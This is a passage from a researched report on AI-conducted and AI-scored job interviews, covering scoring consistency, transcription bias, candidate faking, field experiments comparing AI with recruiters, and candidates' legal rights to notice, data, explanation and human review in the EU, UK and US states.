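Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested more general changes in wording. GPT-5.4-mini wrote each answer in a standard, a conversational and a concise version. In the first round, 27 groups of three appeared to have the same content and to deserve the same decision. An AI evaluator that gave numerical scores reached the same decision on all three versions in 23 of those groups. An evaluator that first sorted the evidence into positive, negative and insufficient was consistent in 25. In one of the other two groups, about a shop system that created duplicate orders, this second evaluator advanced the candidate on one version and rejected the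 candidate on the other two.

These results come from invented candidates, and software checked whether the versions in each group were equivalent. In the final round, 25 of 72 groups failed that check. Rewording an answer without changing its content is evidently difficult, so there is reason for some caution about the hedging results too.

Alsayed also tried a safeguard that withheld a decision unless all three versions led to the same one. In the final round, it withheld 11 more decisions, but ten of those had agreed with the reference judgments. The safeguard would also be awkward in practice, because a real candidate gives only one version and the employer would need software to write the other two.

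The variety of English a candidate speaks may affect scores more than single phrases do. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored interview transcripts from India and the UK. The researchers swapped details such as gender, caste and region, found that the two groups' scores still differed, and attributed the gap to features of the language.

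Rubin and Grissom checked whether the models treated groups differently than the human scorers did. Most differences by race and sex were small and not statistically significant. But on the use of evidence, three of the six models were less favorable to non-White participants than the human scorers were, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale. On awareness of the local job market, some models were more favorable to them. With so many comparisons and only 93 answers, a few such results could be due to chance. The check also can't detect a bias that the models and the human scorers share.

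### Accents, disabilities and transcription errors

Even if the AI evaluator reads only the transcript, an accent can lower a candidate's score by causing transcription errors. In HireVue's tests of transcription services, error rates ranged from 7% to 30%. The graduate's 42-word reply would have about three wrong words at the lowest rate and about 13 at the highest. With 13 wrong words, much of the story would be unclear from the transcript.

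Huynh and colleagues' experiments suggest that messy transcripts can make scoring much less accurate. The researchers trained small models to predict the experts' scores, in some cases after another model had removed filler words and other noise from the transcripts. This cleanup raised agreement with the experts from 0.17 to 0.32 for one set of models, each trained on a single criterion, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 for a model trained on all the criteria at once.

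A cleanup step can also change the meaning of an answer. It might change "was" to "wasn't" because the rest of the answer makes no sense otherwise, or delete a remark about the cache as a digression. If the employer keeps only the cleaned version, a recruiter who checks the score against the transcript won't find the mistake.

Disabilities can cause the same kinds of errors. Transcription software may garble the words of someone who stutters or whose speech is slurred after a stroke. An AI interviewer may also mistake a long pause for the end of an answer and move on, so the rest of the answer never reaches the transcript. HireVue's check for too little speech could miss an answer that is long but badly transcribed.

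Time limits affect slow speakers even when the transcript is perfect. In a two-minute recorded answer, someone who speaks 150 words a minute can say 300 words, while someone who speaks half as fast can say only 150. Under the graduate's rubric, the slower speaker may miss a 5 by running out of time before giving the last cause. Both candidates get the same question, time limit and rubric, but part of the difference in their scores still comes from how fast they speak.

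A typed interview would remove transcription errors, but it wouldn't suit everyone, and candidates may give shorter answers. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* found that people used significantly fewer words with a chatbot than with a human interviewer, which left both human raters and software with less evidence.

### Can candidates fake a good score?

Psychologists use the term "impression management" for a candidate's efforts to come across well. These can be honest, such as choosing a relevant story and telling it well, or deceptive (called faking), such as exaggerating a role in a project or inventing the project.

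Faking answers can help a candidate. *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a study of ways to discourage faking, reviews research in which people who admitted to it did better in both real and simulated interviews. Some of that research dates from 2007, before language models scored interviews, so human interviewers can be fooled too.

Interviews may still be harder to fake than the tick-box personality questionnaires that some employers use. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* reports on research by Hickman and colleagues into AI-scored video interviews and presents them as a possible alternative to questionnaires, which candidates can easily slant when a job is at stake. Making up a story about staying calm and keeping it consistent for two minutes is harder than ticking "strongly agree" next to "I stay calm under pressure."

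The interview's design can also affect how candidates present themselves. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) compared several designs for recorded interviews, including ones with a chatbot or an animated character, and found that the design could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management. Two employers who use the same questions and rubric but different designs might therefore get different amounts of faking.

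Stuart and colleagues' system ignored empty boasts in tests, but a detailed lie looks like evidence. Suppose a candidate with the graduate's story never tested the cache but says, "I turned the cache off on one customer's laptop, and it crashed again." Under the rubric, that sentence raises the score from 4 to 5. The AI evaluator can quote it accurately, and a recruiter who checks the transcript will find that it meets the criteria. To learn that it was false, the employer would have to ask someone who was there.

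## Do AI interviews and AI scores pick better people?

Three field experiments with job applicants are the best evidence so far, and most of their results favor AI. In the first, an AI interviewer helped a recruiting company find more suitable call center workers than its human interviewers did. In the second, recruiters for junior technical jobs who saw an AI evaluator's report chose candidates who did better in the final interview. In the third, an AI evaluator's scores predicted candidates' later careers better than professional recruiters' scores did, but both predictions were weak.

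Each experiment automated a different part of the process, and each used a different measure of success.

| Experiment | Who asked | Who scored | Compared with | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI interviewer | Recruiters | Human interviewers | Job offers, job starts, a month in the job and some performance records |
| Aka and colleagues | AI interviewer | AI evaluator, whose report recruiters then used | Recruiters with resumes only | Passing a final interview with a hiring manager |
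| Avery and colleagues | Nobody, in most cases: candidates recorded their answers | AI evaluator | Professional recruiters scoring the same interviews | Jobs listed on LinkedIn a year later |

### Human judges, AI interviewer

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the rest choose between the two.

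Both kinds of interview followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. The AI interviewer told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

| Share of all assigned applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative increase |
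|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | 17% |

These figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The 2026 revision reports the same 12% increase in offers and adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

The percentages include everyone assigned to each group, even people who never finished an interview. That makes the result more impressive, because the AI interviewer had problems that human interviewers didn't. In about 5% of its transcripts, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the software failed. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

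More offers don't necessarily mean better choices, because reviewing an AI interview may simply have made recruiters more lenient. PSG had a steady supply of openings, so recruiters made an offer to anyone they thought was good enough. If they had become more lenient, the extra hires should have been less likely to turn up or stay, but they weren't. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of the AI group started work, compared with 69% of the human group.

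The advantage disappears among people who started the job. A month later, 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group were still there, or 82% of each. With AI interviews, the company got more workers from the same number of applicants. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

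The productivity result is based on less data than the other findings. As Zhao and Wei point out, only some of the hires had performance records, and the three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months. Within those records, the differences between the two groups were neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter economically. One month is also a short time to judge a hire, though PSG uses that standard. Call center turnover is very high, with US estimates of up to 60% a year.

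### Did the AI interviewer gather better information?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the results to what they call "controlled variance". Recruiters each interview a little differently. One might ask an applicant about previous jobs, night shifts and salary, while another runs short of time and skips the previous jobs. Two equally good applicants can then seem unequal because different recruiters interviewed them. An AI interviewer covers the topics more consistently and still adapts its follow-up questions, so more of the remaining difference between two transcripts should come from the applicants.

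The transcripts fit this account. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview, and half of the AI interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the human ones. AI interviews also had more back-and-forth exchanges, which were associated with a higher chance of an offer in the human interviews.

Other findings fit it less well. Recruiters cut short about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, compared with about 7% for the AI interviewer. A recruiter who stops after learning that an applicant can't get to work has covered fewer topics but may not have missed anything useful.

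Recruiters also scored the AI interviews slightly higher than their own, an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, but relied on those scores less when deciding whether to make an offer. The scores had 30% to 50% less influence, depending on the statistical controls, and the language test counted for more. If the AI interviews contained better information, one might expect recruiters to rely on them more. But recruiters always knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and perhaps they trusted a conversation more when they had taken part in it.

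Random assignment therefore gives strong evidence that the AI interviewer increased hiring, but much weaker evidence about why. If consistency is the reason, a company might get some of the same benefit by making its human interviewers follow the guide more closely.

The results may not apply to other kinds of jobs, since these were entry-level positions paying about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that today's voice AI is probably best suited to structured, high-volume hiring. AI interviews also didn't speed up hiring. They took place sooner, but recruiters took longer to review them, and the median successful remote applicant started work after 22 days instead of 19. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became the company's unpaid chief AI economist.

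### Recruiters with an AI report

Aka and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with micro1, tested whether the company's AI interview tells recruiters something that resumes don't.

In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four types of junior technical job, and 1,108 of them completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided those 1,108 between two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw each candidate's resume and an automated resume score, but only one also saw the AI evaluator's report. The recruiters shortlisted candidates, and a hiring manager interviewed all of those shortlisted without seeing the AI reports or knowing which recruiters had chosen whom.

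Of the candidates chosen with the help of the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The recruiters who had the report picked people whose resume scores were 5.6 points lower on average, but about 48% of their picks were rated at least Mid-level on every skill, compared with 23% of the other recruiters' picks.

Only 140 people reached the final interview stage, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The difference in pass rates was 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 34 points. The result also counts as failures 32 people who didn't turn up. Leaving them out raises the pass rates to about 58% and 38%.

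The second experiment tested the AI interview in an ordinary hiring campaign for a junior web developer. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants to a track that began with an AI interview and the rest to conventional screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each track. Nineteen finalists from the AI track passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 12 from the conventional track.

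A difference of seven people could easily be luck. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the finalists between the tracks, a gap at least this large came up about 15% of the time. The AI track also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from. In one of the paper's simulations, the larger applicant pool alone produced a gap of 4.5 percentage points, compared with the 20 observed.

Part of the benefit may have come from selecting people who were willing to finish the interview, regardless of their scores. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the AI interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Neither group had advanced in this hiring campaign. The people who finished were probably looking harder for work, which an employer could also learn from a much shorter task.

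The report was useful mainly as a check on resumes. About 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI evaluator rated them Not Familiar. The rate was almost the same among 720 earlier micro1 candidates.

They also used micro1's records to see where the AI interview adds most. They trained one statistical model to predict who would pass the final interview from resumes and other basic information, and another that also used the AI ratings. Given one candidate who passed and one who failed, the first model would rank the one who passed higher 62% of the time for junior jobs, and the second would do so 79% of the time. For other jobs, adding the AI ratings raised the figure from 78% to 86%. Because the ratings helped more for junior jobs, Aka and colleagues regard their experimental results as close to the most that an AI interview can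 deliver. One weakness of these records, which the experiments avoided, is that some hiring managers may have heard about the AI ratings before making their decision.

Neither experiment compared the AI interview with a first interview by a person, so the results don't show that AI is better at first interviews. Both also followed candidates only as far as another interview. Like much of the evidence for coding tests, they didn't measure job performance, so a candidate could impress both the AI evaluator and the hiring manager and still do the job badly.

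### AI and human scores of the same answers

Avery and colleagues recruited applicants in the United States for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators, and compared AI and human scores for 1,019 interviews. The AI evaluator read only the transcripts, while four professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same rubric. About a year after the candidates applied, the researchers looked for them on LinkedIn and found roughly 80%.

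The table shows how much a candidate's chance of each outcome rose, in percentage points, when their score was one standard deviation higher. It also shows how much of the variation between candidates each score explained by itself.

| Outcome after a year | AI score: increase | AI score: variation explained | Human score: increase | Human score: variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 2.0% | 3.9 | 0.6% |
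| Employed, if unemployed when applying | 7.9 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| Senior job title | 6.1 | 1.4% | −1.2 | 0.1% |

(The paper's text gives 9.5 points for the first AI figure, but its table gives 7.2.)

A score that explains 2% of the variation predicts any one person's future poorly. If one candidate found a new job and another didn't, the one who found a job would have had the higher AI score about 58% of the time and the higher human score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

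Even a weak forecast can help an employer that hires many people. About 44% of candidates with an average AI score had a new job or role a year later. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figure would be about 53% for the top quarter of candidates and 35% for the bottom quarter. The AI score also added some information beyond an automated resume score, which was a weak predictor too. Together, the two scores explained about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

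The AI evaluator's lead over the recruiters is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers included both scores in one calculation for new jobs, the AI score's effect was 5.8 points larger, with a standard error of 3.3. That difference is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. The lead was clearest for senior job titles, but that outcome is the least convincing because the researchers hadn't listed it in advance and it counts people who already had a senior title when they applied.

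The comparison also favors the AI evaluator because most candidates got a score from only one of the four recruiters, and an average of several recruiters' scores would probably have been a better forecast.

LinkedIn profiles are a rough measure of how good someone is at a job. A new job shows that another employer chose the candidate, possibly after an interview that rewarded the same skills, and it may be a worse job than the last one. A programmer who does excellent work and stays in the same job counts as unsuccessful on the first measure. Some people don't update their profiles, though the results were similar when the researchers included only those who had recently reacted to a LinkedIn post.

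### Why the recruiters' scores were less useful

Avery and colleagues found three patterns in the recruiters' scores that may explain why they predicted less.

Recruiters seem to have made up their minds early. Their scores for the first answer had a correlation of more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer. For the AI evaluator, which scored the answers separately, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. The recruiters may have been anchoring, which means letting a first impression influence later judgments. If their scores were closely correlated only because good candidates gave five good answers, the AI scores should have been as closely correlated. Adding the later answers to the first improved the AI evaluator's forecast of who would find a new job but hardly changed the recruiters' forecast.

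Unlike the AI scores, the recruiters' scores also drifted over the day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order, so the candidates they saw in the morning should have been about as good as those in the evening. Scores were lowest in the late morning, rose around midday, leveled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. Scores from later in the day were also less closely related to who found a new job.

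The recruiters also used only part of the scale, with almost half of their scores between 3 and 4 out of 5, which left many candidates tied. The AI evaluator's scores were more spread out. This makes it easier to rank people, but it is useful only if the differences in scores reflect real differences between candidates.

The study had only four recruiters, all from one firm, so the size of these effects could be quite different elsewhere. The AI evaluator's advantage also came from a trained scoring model. Prompted scoring can bunch candidates together much as people do, as the audit of nine language models showed.

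### Who made the shortlists?

The AI evaluator and the recruiters would have shortlisted noticeably different groups. Avery and colleagues compared the top quarter of candidates by AI score with the top quarter by recruiter score. They use "underrepresented minorities" to mean racial groups other than White and Asian, mainly Black and Hispanic candidates.

| Group | Share of scored candidates | Share of the recruiters' top quarter | Share of the AI evaluator's top quarter |
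|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

Of the candidates the AI evaluator ranked in the top tenth, 42.2% were men and 42.0% were from underrepresented minorities. The recruiters' list for the top tenth was the same as their list for the top quarter, because so many candidates tied at the cutoff.

The researchers correctly describe the AI shortlists as more diverse, but that doesn't necessarily make them closer to equal treatment. If each list had 250 names, the AI evaluator would have picked about 20% of the men and 31% of the women, and the recruiters about 26% of the men and 22% of the women. The gap is larger on the AI list, so any concern about adverse impact there would be about men. The mix of jobs complicates the comparison, since women made up 71% of applicants for content creator and 21% for programmer.

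Different selection rates don't show which list was better. One way to check is to compare how well the scores forecast careers for each group. Avery and colleagues found no difference by sex or race for either set of scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasts were so weak that a moderate difference would be hard to detect.

In a survey of applicants in the Philippines experiment, 3.3% of those in the AI group said the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. This finding is tentative because only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and fewer than 100 in the two groups reported discrimination (Jabarian and Henkel).

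### Who dropped out before anyone scored them?

An AI evaluator can only rank people who finish the interview, and many applicants in Avery and colleagues' experiment didn't. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a one-way recorded interview, a live video interview with a person, or no interview. The last group only had to click a link to say they were still interested.

| Next step | All applicants who completed it | Top quarter by resume score who completed it |
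|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% | 89% |
| Live video interview | 68% | 70% |
| One-way recorded interview | 40% | 40% |

The drop from 85% to 40% is a relative fall of 53%. The live interview is a fairer comparison because any interview takes more effort than a click, although the live-interview group had only 94 people. Compared with the live interview, the recorded one reduced completion by about 41%.

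People with the best resumes dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, so the dropouts weren't just weak applicants, whom employers might not mind losing. Aka and colleagues describe the effect as concentrated among the most qualified applicants, which overstates what Avery and colleagues' figures show. Either way, the employer loses many strong candidates without ever seeing their answers.

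Women were also 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, though both were equally likely to click the link. An employer that introduced recorded interviews would therefore have a more heavily male pool to choose from. Going by the shortlists above, human scoring would then slightly favor men within that pool, while AI scoring would favor women.

AI scoring doesn't seem to be what put people off. The researchers told some applicants that AI would score their recordings and others that people would. Completion rates differed by only about three points, which could be chance. Requiring video instead of audio made a larger difference, of about six points.

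The researchers showed job ads and interview invitations to 606 people with relevant skills. Those who saw an invitation to a recorded interview guessed the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those invited to a live one guessed 21%. Participants also rated the recorded interview less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one. People who thought the process was unfair, or that they had more competition, said they were less likely to take part. Both guesses were reasonable, since software makes it cheap to interview everybody.

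Completion was even lower in the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, where 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never finished it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the experiment had no human interview for comparison. Age, education, experience, sex and resume quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

The interview also shifted work from the employer to the applicants. The researchers estimate that it cut recruiters' workload from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants, nearly all of whom were rejected, spent 4,170 hours answering questions. That is about 53 applicant hours for each recruiter hour saved.

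Applicants in the Philippines were much more willing to be interviewed by AI. When Jabarian and Henkel let them choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI interviewer over a person. One likely reason is that the AI interviewer could call at any time, even straight after the invitation. Those who chose it had slightly lower scores on the language and reasoning tests than those who chose a person. All these applicants were choosing between two interviews for a job they wanted, rather than deciding whether to spend half an hour on an application that might lead to nothing.

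### How the results compare with older research on interviews

Long before AI interviews, psychologists studied whether interviews predict how well people do their jobs. In structured interviews, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers rate the answers on a common scale, while in unstructured ones interviewers ask what they like. In a 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett and colleagues lowered these estimates to 0.42 and 0.19 in 2022. Structured interviews still had the highest correlation of the selection methods they compared.

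The two sets of figures differ mainly because of a statistical correction. Employers can measure job performance only among people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, those people's scores vary less, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore often adjust it upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, especially in studies that tested people who already had the job. Those employees hadn't been hired using the test, so their scores should have varied almost as much as applicants' scores.

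In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that such employees are still a selected group, because their employer chose them by other methods that may be related to the test and some poor performers have since left. Leaving out the correction would then make the test look worse than it is. The two sets of estimates differ in the size of the correlations, but structured interviews do better than unstructured ones in both.

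The AI scores in Avery and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of only about 0.14 with getting a new job (the square root of the 2% in the table). This isn't directly comparable with the older figures for traditional structured interviews, which are for performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor, and are corrected for how unreliable those ratings are. Professional recruiters' scores for the same structured interviews had a correlation of about 0.08 with getting a new job, so much of the gap between the AI scores and the older figures probably comes from using LinkedIn as the measure.

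The older research gives good reason to expect AI interviews to work, because they ask everyone about the same topics and apply one rubric, which is what makes an interview structured. It gives less reason to trust a particular AI evaluator, because the scores in that research came mostly from people. To test an AI evaluator by the same standard, researchers would need to compare its scores with how well people did the job after being hired. Neither Aka and colleagues nor Avery and colleagues had records of job performance. Jabarian and Henkel had some, but human recruiters scored their interviews.

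## What does the law entitle a candidate to know?

A job candidate in the EU or the UK can usually get a copy of the interview transcript and the scores by asking. US candidates are generally entitled to much less, often only a notice that the employer uses AI, and in many states not even that. None of the rules in the table gives a candidate the full rubric, the weights and the cut score.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach automated coding tests? |
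|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for hiring systems | Start on December 2, 2027 | Only if AI does the scoring |
| UK data protection law, amended in 2025 | In force, with new rules on automated decisions since February 2026 | Yes, with an exception for exam answers |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Only if a computer worked out part of the scoring rule |
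| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | In force since 2020 | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | In force since January 1, 2026 | Probably only if AI does the scoring |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Covers decisions from January 1, 2027 | Probably yes |
| California privacy law | Access rights in force, rules on automated decisions bind employers from January 1, 2027 | Yes |
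| California civil rights regulations on hiring software | In force since October 2025 | Yes |

Two of these dates changed in 2026, so older guides often give the wrong ones. The EU's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The change took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

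Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination starting June 30, 2026. A federal court blocked its enforcement that April, and in May the governor signed a replacement that is mostly about notice (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Congress could still override some state AI laws, but the most comprehensive draft federal bill would leave state rules on AI in employment alone, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

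A rule's definitions determine whether it covers coding tests. Privacy laws cover personal data however the employer processes it, but rules about AI usually don't cover a program that only adds up points for test cases. New York's rules, for example, apply only if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights to improve accuracy. A test whose point values an employer typed in wouldn't meet that definition, though CodeSignal's original Coding Score might have, because it came from a machine-learning algorithm.

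### Notice that AI is used

New York City requires the most warning. Employers must tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated employment decision tool on them. But they can post the notice in a job ad or on their careers page, so a candidate may never see it.

The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the AI score as one factor among several and post nothing, and candidates cannot check from outside whether the recruiters use the score that way.

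Illinois has two notice rules. The older one covers employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and then analyze the videos with AI. They must tell each applicant about the AI before the interview and get consent. This rule fits a one-way recorded interview, but an audio call with an AI interviewer produces no video. The newer rule requires notice whenever an employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring. The legislature left the timing and form of that notice to the state's human rights department.

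In the EU, the GDPR requires employers to tell candidates in advance about decisions that software makes alone. It has no equivalent rule for an AI score that a recruiter then reviews. The AI Act fills part of this gap. Since August 2026, it has required suppliers of software that talks to people to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This should cover an AI interviewer, but not an AI evaluator that only scores a recording. The act also requires employers to tell candidates about high-risk systems that help make decisions about them, but that duty has been delayed.

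Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will have one of the widest notice rules in the US. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter-reviewed AI interview would normally qualify, and a coding test with a cut score most likely would too. The rule excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for a person, so an employer whose recruiters score every AI interview themselves might not have to give notice. A prominent public posting satisfies the notice requirement, as in New York.

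Connecticut will follow on October 1, 2027, when its new law begins to require notices that cover a tool's purpose, trade name, data categories and assessment methods, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The criteria

Candidates can sometimes find out what an employer is measuring, but rarely what earns a high score. In New York, an employer's notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. In Illinois, an employer must explain before a recorded video interview how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates.

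A notice telling the fictional graduate that the interview assessed problem solving and communication would probably satisfy both laws. But it wouldn't include what the graduate needed to know, which is what a 5 for problem solving requires.

The GDPR entitles candidates to more, but only for decisions that software makes alone. Employers must then give "meaningful information about the logic involved", both in advance and on request. From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require something similar, but only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, and companies can leave out trade secrets.

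Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. The ban does not cover software that analyzes only a transcript.

### A copy of the data

The best precedent for candidates is a 2017 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an accounting exam and asked the institute that ran it for his script. It arose under the law that preceded the GDPR, but both laws define personal data in nearly the same way.

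If the graduate had applied in Dublin, the employer would therefore have to hand over any recording and transcript it still held. It would probably also have to hand over the two competency scores and the AI evaluator's written reasons, since they assess the candidate's answers as an examiner's comments do. Under the GDPR, the employer must reply free of charge within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

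The Court excluded exam questions because they are not information about the candidate. By this reasoning, candidates who take a coding test would be entitled to the program they submitted and its results, but probably not to the hidden test cases. An employer could use the same argument to withhold a rubric.

The UK has kept the right to a copy, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 states that employers need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. Under an older exception, people can't use this right to obtain what they wrote or recorded during an exam, and the definition of "exam" includes other tests of knowledge, skill or ability. An employer could plausibly use the exception to withhold a candidate's code, and might try it with interview answers. The exception doesn't cover the marks or the marker's comments, though the employer may have longer to provide them.

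California comes closest to this among the US jurisdictions in the table. Its privacy law has fully covered job applicants since 2023, and it defines personal information to include inferences about a person's abilities and aptitudes, a description that fits an interview score. Companies have 45 days to respond to a request and can extend that once by another 45 days. The law applies only to larger for-profit businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to some companies that handle a lot of personal data.

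The other US rules offer less:

- **New York City:** candidates can ask what type of data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it, but not for the data itself.
- **Illinois:** applicants can have a recorded video interview deleted within 30 days of asking, which is no help to someone who wants to see the score.
- **Colorado:** from January, employers must give rejected candidates who ask for it instructions for requesting and correcting their personal data. Colorado's privacy act excludes job applicants, as National Law Review notes. The new act lifts that exclusion expressly for corrections, and it is less clear that it also does so for copies.

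### A reason for the result

The strongest right to an explanation comes from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because an automated credit check had found them not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

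An explanation of that kind would be useful after an AI interview. The graduate's might read, "You received 4 for problem solving because you did not say how you ruled out the cache. With that explanation you would have received 5, and your total would have been 80 instead of 70." This wouldn't disclose the prompt or the model. HireVue usually describes the competency and the level the candidate reached, which would probably not be enough because it doesn't connect the level to anything the candidate said.

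The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

All this applies fully only to automated decisions, and employers will often reply that a recruiter made the decision. The AI Act gives people a right to explanation without that limit. They will be able to ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harms them and what the decision's main elements were. But the right depends on the act's definition of high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas lists the section containing that definition among the provisions delayed to December 2027, so candidates can't safely rely on the right until then. Even then, the act will cover most systems already on the market only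 if their design changes significantly.

If an automated score materially influences a rejection, Colorado law will require the employer to send the candidate an explanation within 30 days, even if the candidate doesn't ask for one. The explanation must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and tell the candidate how to find out the product's name, version and developer and what kinds of personal data it used. The law does not require employers to disclose the score or the reason for it. The version number could still matter, because a change of model can change who passes.

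California's coming rules go further for decisions without real human involvement. Candidates will be able to ask how the software processed their information to produce its output and how the employer used that output.

### Human review

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. European regulators' guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. Even then, the candidate can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

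Much depends on what "solely" means. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The same reasoning should help some interview candidates. In the earlier example, where a recruiter read only the 30 highest-scoring reports out of 400, the other 370 candidates were rejected on their scores alone. They would have a good argument that software made the decision, whatever the employer's policy. The graduate's argument would be weaker, since a recruiter listened to part of the recording and disagreed with a score.

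Since February 2026, UK law has generally allowed employers to let software make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health information. Employers must tell candidates about such decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. These rules apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. UK courts can consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but don't have to follow them, because both came after Brexit.

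Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, the training to review it, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The reviewer must also look at the relevant primary evidence and not default to the software's output. For an AI interview, that evidence would presumably include the recording or transcript, not only the AI evaluator's report.

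Colorado employers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the requirement. An employer with 370 rejected candidates could argue that reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of the software. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 1, 2027, and those rules may settle when employers can rely on that argument.

California will let people opt out of some automated decisions. Employers don't have to offer this choice if they let candidates appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They are also exempt if they use the software only to assess how well someone could do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many interview vendors would say their product meets this second exception. New York City requires employers' notices to tell candidates how to request an alternative process or an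 accommodation, but its rules don't require employers to provide an alternative. Disability law may separately require an accommodation.

### Correcting or contesting the result

A candidate has a much better chance of correcting a transcript than a score. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice said that candidates can't use the right to correct personal data to improve their exam answers afterward, but they can use it if the record is wrong, for example because someone mixed up two scripts or lost part of an answer.

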